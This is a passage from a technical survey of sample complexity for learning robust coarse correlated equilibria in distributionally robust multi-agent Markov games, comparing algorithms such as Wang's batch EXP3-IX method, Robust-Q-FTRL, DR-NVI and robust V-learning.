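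The obvious rule is to treat the sampled state $s'$ as if it were the whole distribution and apply the robust backup to it. Nature then moves a probability of $\rho$ from $s'$ to the worst state, which gives $(1-\rho)\,u(s')+\rho\min u$. The average of this over the nominal distribution is

$$(1-\rho)\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u(s')+\rho\min u ,$$

which is exactly the backup of the contamination set with level $\theta=\rho$. A learner that draws one sample per round therefore solves the wrong game, and does so more accurately the longer it runs. In the two-stage A/B/D game with a radius of 0.2, it would value a success probability of 0.2 at 0.16, although nature can reduce it to 0.

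### Contamination sets need only one sample

If the uncertainty set really is a contamination set, the formula above is the right one. Jiao and Li keep all of Q-FTRL's steps and change the sample payoff to

$$q(b)=r_{i,h}(s,a)+(1-\theta)\,\hat V_{i,h+1}(s')+\theta\min_{x}\hat V_{i,h+1}(x).$$

Taking the minimum requires no samples, because the algorithm has already computed the next stage's values. The payoff estimate is correct on average, and its errors cancel as before.

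Contamination also shrinks the span of the values by a factor of $1-\theta$ at each stage. Jiao and Li show that the value estimates, even with their bonuses, have a span of at most $3\min\{H,1/\theta\}$. They therefore replace $H$ by $\min\{H,1/\theta\}$ in the learning rate and the bonus, and the total becomes

$$\frac{H^3S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}\min\Big\{H,\frac1\theta\Big\}.$$

For $\theta=0$ this is the bound for ordinary games. With 100 stages and $\theta=0.2$ it is a twentieth of that bound, the same reduction that DR-NVI gets from TV balls of radius 0.2. For levels bounded away from 1, Jiao and Li prove a lower bound that again has $\max_iA_i$ in place of the sum and is otherwise the same. Their method is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors for a fixed number of agents. No other method for robust Markov games with several active agents comes this close to its lower bound.

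The theorem covers every error up to $H$, whereas DR-NVI's guarantee requires $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}}$. Jiao and Li point out that this amounts to a burn-in cost, a minimum number of samples needed for the guarantee to apply. For DR-NVI it is of order $H^3S\prod_iA_i$, which includes the number of joint actions as a factor.

What one gives up is the freedom to choose the set, and all agents share one level $\theta$ in the theorem.

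### A batch per action for fictitious sets

For TV distance, a learner can reduce the bias by drawing several samples before it computes a payoff. Robust-Q-FTRL, which Shi, Gai and colleagues propose for fictitious sets, draws $N$ next states in every round for every state and each of an agent's own actions. The other agents' actions come from their current strategies, so the $N$ samples estimate the averaged transition, which is the centre of the ball in a fictitious set. The agent then uses the clipping formula to apply the robust backup to the empirical distribution, and otherwise proceeds as in Q-FTRL.

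The guarantee needs $K$ of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and $N$ of order $H^2\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}/\varepsilon^2$. The total is

$$\frac{H^6S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^4}\min\Big\{H,\frac1{\rho_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

Up to logarithms, $N$ equals the number of samples that DR-NVI draws for each joint action. DR-NVI draws its samples once, but Robust-Q-FTRL draws new ones in every round because the averaged transitions change with the strategies. Multiplying $N$ by the number of rounds gives the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$. In an ordinary game, errors from different rounds cancel, so each round can be very inaccurate. The robust backup is nonlinear, so the errors do not fully cancel, and this analysis requires each round to be accurate by itself.

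This was the first algorithm for robust Markov games whose sample bound avoids the product of the action counts without requiring tiny radii. Its bound is still far from the known lower bound, which is the one for DR-NVI. That lower bound also applies here because only one agent has a choice in its hard games, which makes the fictitious set an ordinary set of TV balls. Apart from the difference between the sum and the maximum of the action counts, the two bounds differ by a factor of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is 4,000 with ten stages and an error of 0.5.

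### One shared batch for joint-action TV balls

In November 2026 Wang removed the product of the agents' action counts for the standard model, which has a TV ball around each joint action's transition distribution. Each batch of samples must then come from a single joint action. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds with probability 1 or 0.2, depending on the other agent's coin flip, and the radius is 0.4. One sample per round gives an average payoff of 0.36, the contamination value. A large batch that redraws the other agent's action for each sample gives 0.2, the fictitious value. A large batch from one joint action gives 0.6 or 0, depending on that action, and the average over rounds is 0.3, the correct value for joint-action balls.

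Like Q-FTRL, Wang's algorithm works backwards through the stages. At stage $h<H$ and state $s$, let $v_i$ be the values that agent $i$ has learned for the next stage. The agents play the local game for $T$ rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. Every agent draws an action from its own current strategy $x_i$, which gives a joint action $a$.
2. The learner asks the simulator for $n$ next states under $a$ and forms their empirical distribution $\hat p$.
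3. Every agent computes its payoff $\hat g_i=r_{i,h}(s,a)+\mathcal T_{\rho_i}(\hat p,v_i)$ from this same batch, using its own radius and its own values.
4. Every agent updates the weight of the action it played.

Each round uses $n$ samples regardless of the number of agents. But each agent learns the payoff of only one of its actions per round, while an agent in Q-FTRL gets a sample payoff for all of them.

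The update in step 4 is EXP3-IX, a bandit algorithm by Gergely Neu. The agent first converts its payoff into a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1 and then multiplies the weight of the played action $b$ by

$$\exp\Big(-\gamma_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{x_i(b)+\gamma_i}\Big).$$

The strategy for the next round is proportional to the weights. Dividing by the probability $x_i(b)$ corrects for how seldom the agent tries $b$. With this correction alone, a loss of 0.5 on an action with probability 0.01 would count as 50 when the agent plays it and as 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. Such large jumps make learning erratic, and the small constant $\gamma_i$ in the denominator reduces them. With $\gamma_i=0.01$, the same loss counts as 25 and averages 0.25. The estimate is too low for rare actions, so the agent tries them a little more often than it otherwise would, which is the implicit exploration that "IX" stands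 for.

After $T$ rounds, the recommendation rule for the state is an even mixture of the $T$ product distributions that the agents played. The device picks one of these rounds uniformly at random, keeps it secret, and draws each agent's action from the strategy that the agent held in that round. It stores $T\sum_iA_i$ probabilities instead of the table of joint actions that DR-NVI's linear programs need. Each agent's average payoff $U_i$ over the $T$ rounds becomes its value for the state, which is used at stage $h-1$.

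At the last stage the rewards are known and no transition follows, so the algorithm uses no samples. It can solve a linear program or, if there are too many joint actions for that, run the same learning procedure on the rewards alone.

### How biased a batch is

The empirical payoff $\hat g_i$ is still biased, and the proof depends on a bound that does not grow with the number of states. Write $\mathrm{sp}(u)$ for the span of $u$ and $p\{u-u_{\min}>\tau\}$ for the probability of a next state worth more than $u_{\min}+\tau$. Wang rewrites the robust backup as

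$$\mathcal T_\rho(p,u)=u_{\min}+\int_0^{\mathrm{sp}(u)}\max\big(p\{u-u_{\min}>\tau\}-\rho,\ 0\big)\,d\tau .$$

Without uncertainty, the area under the curve of these tail probabilities is the average of $u$ minus its minimum. Nature takes probability from the best states first, which lowers each tail probability by $\rho$, or to 0 if it is smaller than $\rho$. The three next states in the earlier example have values 0, 1 and 3 and probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The tail probability is 0.8 for $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and 0.3 for $\tau$ between 1 and 3. A radius of 0.4 lowers these to 0.4 and 0, so the area is $0.4\times1+0\times2=0.4$, as before.

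For each $\tau$, the batch estimates one tail probability by the share of its $n$ next states that exceed the threshold. The average absolute error of such a share is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Subtracting $\rho$ and cutting off at 0 cannot increase the error, and the integral runs over an interval of length $\mathrm{sp}(u)$. The average error of the estimated backup is therefore at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{sp}(u)}{2\sqrt n}.$$

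The bound does not depend on the number of states $S$, because the backup depends only on the one-dimensional distribution of the next-state values. Estimating the transition to within a given TV distance would take more samples as $S$ grows. The bound also holds separately at every joint action, including those the agents never play, so the learner can avoid estimating all joint actions accurately at once, the requirement that makes DR-NVI need so many samples.

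The bias is smaller than this average error and always optimistic, by at most $\mathrm{sp}(u)/(4\sqrt n)$. It arises because a tail probability that comes out too low is cut off at 0, so symmetric errors have a positive average. The example with two equally likely next states and a radius of 1/2 attains the bound with a single sample, where the bias is 1/4. For large batches the bias in that example is about $0.2/\sqrt n$, so 100 samples still leave 0.02, and halving the bias takes four times as many. A better proof therefore could not improve the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for this estimator.

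That example is a worst case, because the tail probability equals the radius. If success has probability 0.8 and the radius is 0.2, the bias comes only from batches in which fewer than a fifth of the samples succeed. With ten samples per batch, it is below one in a million. But the lower-bound games for DR-NVI also put the probability of success just above the radius, so such cases can't be dismissed as unusual.

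### Why the agents' rounds add up to an equilibrium

Each agent has to learn how well its other actions would have done, although it never sees their payoffs. Bandit algorithms handle this if the losses of all actions are fixed before the agent draws its action. In this algorithm, the simulator draws the batch only after the joint action is known, so the losses are not fixed beforehand.

Wang's proof uses a thought experiment in which the simulator, before each round, secretly prepares a table with one batch for every joint action and then reveals only the batch for the joint action the agents play. This does not change the distribution of the data the agents see. For agent $i$, the table and the others' actions determine the loss of each of its own actions, and both are independent of the action it draws, so the standard bandit argument applies. The table exists only in the proof, so its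 size does not increase the number of samples the algorithm draws.

All agents use the same batch, so their errors are dependent. The proof still holds because it analyzes one agent at a time and adds up the probabilities that each analysis fails. The number of agents therefore enters the bound only inside a logarithm.

Two inequalities come out of this. Let $C_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff in the local game if everyone obeys the learned rule, and let $M_i$ be its best payoff from a fixed action while the others obey. Let $d_h$ be a bound on the range of the local payoffs, and let $\Lambda$ be a logarithm of the size of the game and the inverse failure probability. Then, with high probability,

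$$|C_i-U_i|\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{sp}(v_i)}{2\sqrt n}+d_h\sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{T}},\qquad M_i-U_i\ \le\ d_h\Big(3\sqrt{\frac{A_i\Lambda}{T}}+\frac{\Lambda}{T}\Big).$$

The bias appears only on the left side, because on the right side it helps the agent. The optimistic estimates overstate what a deviation would earn, so the true payoff $M_i$ can only be lower. The factor $A_i$ on the right arises because the agent sees only one action's payoff per round.

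### Adding up the stages

Wang sets the allowed error of each inequality to $\varepsilon_0=\varepsilon/(2H)$. This calls for

$$T_h\approx\frac{256\,A_*d_h^2\Lambda}{\varepsilon_0^2}\quad\text{rounds of}\quad n_h\approx\frac{d_{h+1}^2}{\varepsilon_0^2}\quad\text{samples},$$

where $A_*$ is the largest of the agents' action counts. The range $d_h$ is the sum of $(1-\rho_{\min})^k$ for $k$ from 0 to $H-h$, as in the span argument for DR-NVI, and never exceeds $D=\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}$.

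By Wang's rule for local errors, the equilibrium gap is at most twice the sum of those errors over the stages. The last stage has no error, so the gap is at most $2(H-1)\varepsilon_0$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. For example, with ten stages and $\varepsilon=1$, each inequality may be off by $\varepsilon_0=0.05$ per stage, and the gap is at most 0.9.

Since $\varepsilon_0^{-4}=16H^4/\varepsilon^4$, multiplying rounds by batch size and summing over stages and states gives the theorem. Up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-robust CCE, for $\varepsilon$ at most 1, from

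$$\frac{SA_*H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples. The radii can differ between agents and take any value from 0 to 1. The output is Markov, and the guarantee holds from every starting state at once.

### When the new bound is smaller

DR-NVI's bound for the same game is $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$. Dividing one by the other shows that Wang's is smaller when

$$\frac{\prod_iA_i}{A_*}>\frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

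With ten actions per agent, ten stages, a radius of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=1$, $D=10$ and the right side is $10^2\times10^3=100{,}000$. The left side is $10^{m-1}$ for $m$ agents, so the bounds are equal at six agents and Wang's is smaller from seven on. This threshold depends on the other quantities, as the table shows for agents with ten actions each.

| Stages | Radius | $\varepsilon$ | $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Wang's bound is smaller from |
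|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 800 | 4 agents |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100,000 | 7 agents |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,000,000 | 9 agents |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000,000 | 9 agents |

Agents with few actions push it up. With two actions each, the second row's game needs 18 agents.

These figures ignore constants and logarithms. With the constants from the two proofs, ten states and a failure probability of 5%, the second row's crossover comes at five agents instead of seven. DR-NVI then needs about 540 trillion samples and Wang's algorithm about 270 trillion. The constants and logarithms nearly cancel. The shift comes from replacing $D$ with the actual ranges $d_h$, which are much smaller than 10 towards the end of the game and reduce the total by a factor of about 20. Both sample counts are too large for a practical experiment, so the comparison is about how the two requirements grow.

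The next table compares the methods. The last column gives the leading term for seven agents with ten actions each, ten states, ten stages, a radius or contamination level of 0.1, and $\varepsilon=1$. In the contamination row, $D$ is $\min\{H,1/\theta\}$.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-FTRL | none | $SH^4\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 7 million |
| Jiao and Li | contamination | $SH^3D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 7 million |
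| Robust-Q-FTRL | fictitious TV | $SH^6D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 7 billion |
| Wang | joint-action TV | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | 100 billion |
| DR-NVI | joint-action TV | $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 trillion |

Only the last two rows concern the same problem. A designer who has a reason to prefer contamination sets gets a much smaller bound, but the smaller bound alone is not a reason to prefer them.

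### Towards a quadratic rate

For joint-action TV balls, no known method has both a sample bound that avoids the product $\prod_iA_i$ and a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$. If every radius is 0, a single next state gives an unbiased payoff estimate, so Wang's algorithm can use batches of one and needs $SA_*H^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples. This is below Q-FTRL's bound when all agents have the same number of actions and there are more agents than stages. For positive radii, the algorithm needs larger batches, which multiply the sample count by a term of order $H^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$.

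An unbiased estimate of the robust backup would avoid large batches. Multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that Jose Blanchet and Peter Glynn developed for functions of averages, provides such estimates by drawing a random number of samples. Researchers have used it for robust learning by a single agent. In an early version the expected number of samples was infinite, but later work fixed this. The technique divides by the probability of the batch size it drew, so a single estimate can be very large, while EXP3-IX needs losses between 0 and 1. Whether the two can be combined is an open question.

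The best achievable rate is also unclear. The lower bound for DR-NVI has the same powers of $S$ and $A_*$ as Wang's bound but is smaller by a factor of $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$. It assumes a fixed sampling plan, and Wang notes that a sharp result would need a lower bound that also covers learners that choose each query based on earlier answers.

The bias bound does not carry over to other distances because it relies on the tail formula, which is specific to TV distance. With a KL set, nature can only reach next states that have positive nominal probability, so a learner whose batch misses a rare bad state underestimates the harm nature can do. Suppose that a state worth 0 has nominal probability 0.001, every other next state is worth 1, and the KL radius is 0.25. Nature can raise the probability of the bad state to about 0.07, so the backup is about 0.93. A batch of 100 samples misses the bad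 state about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 1. With TV balls, the learner accounts for the worst state even if the batch misses it. Wang leaves KL sets and sets based on $\chi^2$, another common divergence, as open problems.

### What a robust correlated equilibrium would demand

All three robust methods learn a CCE. To reach a robust CE, the agents would have to keep swap regret small, which is a stricter requirement than keeping external regret small, as EXP3-IX and FTRL do.

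Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a standard way to do this. The agent runs $A_i$ copies of its learner, one for each action $b$, and copy $b$ proposes a distribution $q_b$ over replacements for $b$. The agent then plays a strategy $x$ that the proposals leave unchanged:

$$x(b')=\sum_bx(b)\,q_b(b')\qquad\text{for every action }b'.$$

Drawing an action from $x$ is then the same as drawing $b$ from $x$ and letting copy $b$ choose what to play. The agent assigns each copy a share $x(b)$ of the loss. If copy $b$ has an average share $z_b$ over $T$ rounds, its regret is of order $\sqrt{A_iz_bT}$. The shares add up to 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the copies' regrets add up to at most order $A_i\sqrt T$, compared with $\sqrt{A_iT}$ for a single learner. The agent therefore needs about $A_i$ times as many rounds for the same accuracy. This is why V-learning's bound contains $\max_iA_i^2$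 for a CE and $\max_iA_i$ for a CCE.

For joint-action TV balls, the rest of Wang's proof seems to carry over. Neither the bias bound nor the table of imagined batches depends on how the agents choose their actions. The recursion for the best modification rule also consists of averages, maxima and robust backups, so errors pass through it in the same way. The resulting bound would probably have $A_*^2$ in place of $A_*$, which means ten times as many samples for agents with ten actions. The proof still needs a high-probability bound on this stricter regret when each loss contains fresh randomness from a batch, and none of the three papers proves one. For fictitious sets, the definition of a robust CE is also missing.

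Ma and colleagues' robust V-learning reaches a robust CE with a number of samples that grows with $\max_iA_i^2$. According to Jiao and Li's summary, however, its main guarantee requires an uncertainty level $\rho$ of at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$. Since uncertainty can lower an obedient agent's value by at most $\rho H(H-1)/2$, any ordinary CE of the nominal model is then already a robust CE up to an error of $\varepsilon/(2S)$, and robust learning adds nothing.

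## Learning from live play, recorded data and large state spaces

The sampling methods for robust games so far rely on a simulator. Agents that learn by playing in the training environment see only the states they reach, and those that learn from recorded data see only what was recorded. This limitation slows learning in an ordinary Markov game but can make it impossible in a robust one, because nature may send the agents to states they would never reach under the nominal model.

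Papers on live play usually measure progress by regret, the sum of the equilibrium gaps of the policies that the agents play in $K$ episodes, with each gap measured from the episode's starting state. If the regret grows like $\sqrt K$, the average gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and a device that picks one of the $K$ policies at random gives an approximate equilibrium. The average gap does not approach zero if the regret grows like $K$.

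### A state that play never reaches

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that, for a single agent with full TV balls, every learning algorithm has regret of order $\rho HK$ on some problem. They attribute this to the "curse of support shift", in which the worst-case model leads to states that the training environment does not. Zheng and Lin (2025) use a small game in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* to extend the result to two agents.

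The game has three stages and starts in a good state, which gives each agent a reward of 1. Under the nominal model, the game stays there for the second stage, gives each agent 1 again, and then gives a final reward of 1 to one of the agents, chosen with equal probability. There is also a bad state, which gives no reward and where the agents' actions determine their chances of getting the final reward. Each agent has a helpful action and a harmful action there, and the helpful one gives it a 0.4 higher chance than the harmful one, whatever the other agent does. (Zheng and Lin leave the probabilities general. The 0.4 comes from setting them to 0.9 and 0.1.) The game has two versions, and an action that is helpful in one is harmful in the other.

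The agents never reach the bad state under the nominal model, so they cannot learn from play which version they are in. With a radius of 0.1, however, nature sends them to that state with probability 0.1. An agent that would play the harmful action there can raise its guarantee by $0.1\times0.4=0.04$ by switching. Each action is harmful in exactly one version, so whatever the learner does, each agent can gain 0.02 per episode on average over the two versions, or 20 over 1,000 episodes. Correlating the agents' actions does not help, because the loss from a harmful action does not depend on what the other agent plays. Zheng and Lin chain copies of the game together to obtain a regret of order $\rho HK$.

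A learner with a simulator could sample the bad state directly and would know which version of the game it was in after a few samples. A small nominal chance of visiting the bad state would help little in live play, because if play reached it once in a million episodes, the agents would need millions of episodes to learn how to act there.

### What a fail state changes

The clipping formula for the robust backup shows where the difficulty enters. It uses the average of the clipped values under the nominal model, which play can estimate, and $u_{\min}$, the value of the worst state, which the agents may never have seen. If $u_{\min}$ is known to be 0, the formula becomes

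$$\mathcal T_\rho(p,u)=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{\sum_{s'}p(s')\min\{u(s'),\alpha\}-\rho\alpha\Big\},$$

which involves only next states that are possible under the nominal model. Lu and colleagues therefore assume that the lowest robust value is 0 at every stage. Zheng and Lin adapt this to games by requiring it for every agent and every policy. The simplest way to satisfy it is a fail state that pays nothing and that the game never leaves, and Farhat and colleagues assume that each agent has at least one.

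Nature then takes a probability of $\rho$ from the best next states and moves it to the fail state. This is equivalent to a game that ends with probability $\rho$ at each step and otherwise makes no nominal next state more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as before. (Zheng and Lin print $\rho$ where this calculation gives $1-\rho$.)

A designer can add a fail state to any game without changing its nominal values, since the nominal model never goes there, but the robust values fall. Zheng and Lin conclude that assuming a fail state loses no generality, which is true only of the nominal game. By the tail formula that Wang uses, a new fail state lowers each robust backup by exactly $\rho u_{\min}$, where $u_{\min}$ is the lowest value among the original states. In the three-stage game, the worst second-stage state is the bad one, worth 0.4 to each agent in equilibrium, and adding a fail state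 lowers the value of the whole game from 2.30 to 2.26.

The reduction is the same for every joint action, so each local game keeps its equilibria. The new game is learnable because nature now prefers the fail state to the bad one, so the agents' guarantee no longer depends on what they do in the bad state. If the real environment takes them to the bad state, they still will not have learned how to act there, but the guarantee of 2.26 was calculated as if that branch were worth nothing.

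The assumption suits problems in which failure is permanent. Zheng and Lin mention patients who may die during treatment and computer games that a player can lose in any round, and Lu and colleagues apply it to inventory control with an emergency state. It poorly describes games whose worst state still gives a high reward. For example, if every state gives a reward of 0.5 per stage for 100 stages, transition errors cannot hurt an agent, and its robust value is 50. If a fail state is added and the uncertainty radius is 0.2, the robust value falls to about 2.5.

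### Optimistic planning from live play

Farhat and colleagues' algorithm, MORNAVI, learns a robust Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE from live play. It repeats three steps in every episode.

1. It estimates the nominal model from all the transitions seen so far.
2. It works backwards through the stages and computes an upper and a lower estimate of every agent's robust payoff for every joint action. The estimates add or subtract a bonus that shrinks as the agents try the joint action more often. In each state it then solves the one-shot game made of the upper estimates.
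3. The agents play the resulting policy for one episode and record what happens.

The upper estimates are high for untried joint actions, so the agents explore them. The upper estimates also bound the equilibrium gap. Because the policy is an equilibrium of the upper estimates, no permitted deviation is worth more than the upper value of following the policy. Following it is worth at least its lower value, so the gap is at most the difference between the upper and lower values.

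This difference shrinks only where the agents collect data. They collect it under the nominal model, but the gap depends on the worst-case model. The fail state resolves this mismatch because nature only moves probability from the nominal next states to the fail state, whose value is known. Errors therefore count for no more under the worst-case model than under the nominal model. In the three-stage game without a fail state, nature instead moves probability to the bad state, where the error never shrinks.

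With TV sets, the regret for all three kinds of equilibrium is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}\,H^2SK\prod_iA_i}$$

up to logarithmic factors. To bring the average gap down to $\varepsilon$, the agents need about $H^2S\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The total number of steps is the same as DR-NVI's bound for a simulator, so given fail states, exploration costs nothing extra in the leading term.

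With KL sets, no fail state is needed, because nature can reach only states that are possible under the nominal model. A milder form of the difficulty remains, because the agents must observe a rare bad state before they can allow for it. The regret bound therefore grows with $1/P_{\min}$, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability. It also contains the square root of $e^{2H^2}$, and $e^{2H^2}$ is about $10^{87}$ with ten stages. Farhat and colleagues remark that another factor of $1/P_{\min}$ can replace the exponential factor.

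They also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{K\prod_iA_i}$ on the regret for a game without support shift, and suggest that dependence on the number of joint actions may be inevitable because the agents need the whole nominal model to find the worst case. Wang has since shown that this reasoning fails for a robust CCE with a simulator, where a batch of samples from each joint action played is enough. The lower bound is also for Nash regret, and in ordinary games a CCE takes far fewer samples to learn than a Nash equilibrium. It is therefore still open whether the data needed to learn a robust CCE through live play must grow with the number of joint actions.

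Lu and colleagues study two players with opposed interests. They show that player 1's regret, the gap between its robust Nash value and what it earns in the worst case, is at most of order $\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,HS\sqrt{A_1A_2K}$ against any opponent that adapts from episode to episode. This guarantee for player 1 does not show that the two players' policies form an equilibrium.

### Robust V-learning

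An earlier algorithm avoids the joint-action factor in live play. Ma and colleagues keep the structure of V-learning but replace the value of the observed next state with an estimate $\hat{\mathcal T}$ of the robust backup:

$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+\hat{\mathcal T}+\beta_t\big).$$

The agent also uses this estimate in the loss it gives to the bandit algorithm. The output is an approximate robust CE that replays parts of training, as in V-learning.

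Two quantities control the guarantee. The diameter $D$ is the largest amount by which two models in the uncertainty set can differ in the probability of a single next state. The estimation error $e$ is the largest error of $\hat{\mathcal T}$ over all stages, states, joint actions and value functions. Writing $A$ for the largest action count, Ma and colleagues prove that the equilibrium gap after $K$ episodes is at most

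$$5DSH^2+O\Big(H\Big(A\sqrt{\frac{H^3S}{K}}+e\Big)\Big)$$

up to logarithms. If $D\le\varepsilon/(SH^2)$ and $e$ is of order $\varepsilon/H$, they state that $SA^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. This equals V-learning's bound for an ordinary CE.

$D$ must be very small. With ten states and ten stages, the first term alone is $5{,}000D$, so a gap of 0.5 requires $D\le0.0001$. As noted earlier for tiny radii, an ordinary CE of the nominal model is then already an approximate robust CE, so ordinary V-learning would be enough.

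As printed, the definition of $D$ also compares models for different joint actions, so the theorem, read literally, covers only games in which actions barely affect the next state. This is probably unintended, since the paper's worked example for contamination sets uses a single joint action.

A second theorem allows larger sets if play reaches every state often enough. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest probability of visiting any given state at any given stage of any episode. For $D$ between $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$ and $p_{\min}/H$, the gap is at most of order

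$$\frac{H}{p_{\min}-DH}\Big(A\sqrt{\frac{H^3S}{K}}+e\Big),$$

and Ma and colleagues give an episode count of $SA^2H^5/(p_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$. This count makes sense only if $DH$ stays well below $p_{\min}$, because the denominator otherwise approaches 0. Since the $S$ visiting probabilities at a stage add up to 1, $p_{\min}$ is at most $1/S$. With ten states and ten stages, $D$ must therefore be below 0.01 even in the most favourable case. Sets of that size can change the equilibria. But the assumption that every state turns up regularly removes the exploration problem, and it excludes the three-stage game, where $p_{\min}$ is 0.

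Both Zheng and Lin and Farhat and colleagues criticise these limits. They describe $p_{\min}$ as a transition probability, although Ma and colleagues define it as the probability of a visit. Farhat and colleagues object more strongly to the estimate $\hat{\mathcal T}$, which they call an oracle. An agent in live play sees one next state per visit. For KL sets, Ma and colleagues suggest computing the backup from the nominal distribution, which the agent would have to know for every joint action. For contamination sets, one next state gives an unbiased estimate, but the theorem requires each estimate to be accurate. Robust V-learning therefore avoids the joint-action factor by not counting the samples needed to learn the worst case.

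### Linear models for large state spaces

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, which rules out games with millions of states or a continuous state space. Linear function approximation assumes that a known list of $d$ features describes each situation well enough that what the agents learn in one state carries over to others.

Zheng and Lin attach nonnegative features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$, which sum to 1, to each state and joint action, and assume

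$$P^0_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^d\phi_j(s,a)\,\mu_{h,j}(s').$$

Every transition is thus a mixture of the same $d$ unknown distributions, with known weights. Nature may change each $\mu_{h,j}$ by at most $\rho_i$ in TV distance, and the robust backup is the weighted average of $d$ separate backups. If every state and joint action has its own feature, then $d=S\prod_iA_i$ and the uncertainty set consists of the usual joint-action balls. With fewer features, the backup is an average of worst cases, so by the convexity of $\mathcal T_\rho$ it is never more pessimistic than the backup for a joint-action ball of the same radius. If each $\mu_{h,j}$ puts all its mass on a single state, the robust backup is the contamination backup with $\theta=\rho_i$.

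The DR-CCE-LSI algorithm also plans optimistically. It uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict clipped next-stage values from the features. It picks the best clipping level for each feature, adds a bonus and then solves the one-shot games for a CCE.

The proof must account for the fact that a small change in payoffs can change a CCE sharply. Suppose agent 1 earns 0.501 from one action and 0.5 from another, and agent 2 earns 1 if agent 1 takes the first action and 0 otherwise. Lowering the 0.501 to 0.499 makes agent 1 switch actions, and agent 2's value drops from 1 to 0. The algorithm avoids such jumps during learning by rounding the payoffs to a fixed, finite set of payoff tables before solving. Games with nearly equal payoffs can then share a policy that is an approximate CCE of each.

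The regret is of order $dH\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}\sqrt K$ under the linear model, a minimum value of 0, and conditions that make play explore all the features. Zheng and Lin show that something like the exploration conditions is necessary for their analysis, because the sum of bonuses in their general bound can grow linearly with $K$ even with three states and two stages. One of their conditions is that every nominal transition has a probability density. Read literally, this excludes games with finitely many states and games with an absorbing fail state, which they use to satisfy the minimum-value assumption.

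If a game has low-dimensional features, the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of joint actions. In a finite game without special structure, $d=S\prod_iA_i$, so the bound does depend on that number. The algorithm also has to solve one-shot games over all joint actions, whatever $d$ is.

*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) allows more general models than linear ones. Player 1 maximises a single payoff, while player 2 and nature both minimise it, so the game stays zero-sum. This suits a defender who faces an attacker and unreliable equipment, but it is not the model in which each agent guards against its own worst case. Regret in the paper is the total shortfall of the players' payoff from the robust minimax value. Zhou and Wei point out that a small regret does not certify an equilibrium. Player 2 may be playing badly, which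 raises the payoff and hides player 1's mistakes.

### Features for each agent separately

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, by Jingchu Gai and Laixi Shi, gives each agent features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ that depend only on the state and its own action, so the feature dimension need not grow with the number of joint actions. For any policies of the other agents, the agent's reward and nominal transition, averaged over the others' actions, must be linear in these features, with unknown coefficients that may depend on those policies. In a finite game, $d=S\max_iA_i$ features always suffice. The natural uncertainty set is then the fictitious one, a TV ball around the averaged transition, and no fail state is needed.

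With a simulator, their algorithm adapts Robust-Q-FTRL. It cannot sample every state, so for each agent it picks at most $d(d+1)/2$ pairs of a state and an action whose features represent all the others. In each round it samples only these pairs and fits the averaged transition by ridge regression. It needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^9d^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples for an $\varepsilon$-robust CCE. The exponents make this worse than Robust-Q-FTRL in small games. For seven agents with ten actions each, ten states, ten stages, a radius of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=1$, the leading term is $10^{15}$ against 7 billion. With a million states but only 20 features it is about $8\times10^{12}$, against $7\times10^{14}$ for Robust-Q-FTRL.

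For live play, Gai and Shi change how the agents interact with the environment instead of assuming a fail state. Given a joint policy and one agent's next-stage values, the agents may play in an environment that uses the worst transitions for those values in that agent's uncertainty set. In the three-stage game, this environment would send them to the bad state one time in ten, so they would learn how to act there. Gai and Shi compare this to robotics and driving research that trains in deliberately difficult simulated conditions. The protocol requires a way to produce the worst transitions on request, so it suits an adjustable simulator much better than the real world.

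The agents do not know the true robust values that define the worst environment, so the algorithm uses pessimistic estimates that improve from round to round. To learn about stage $h$, the agents play the first $h-1$ stages in the approximate worst environment that these estimates define, which lets them reach the states that matter under the worst case. They then play stage $h$ in the nominal environment to collect data from the nominal model, the only one that the linear assumption covers.

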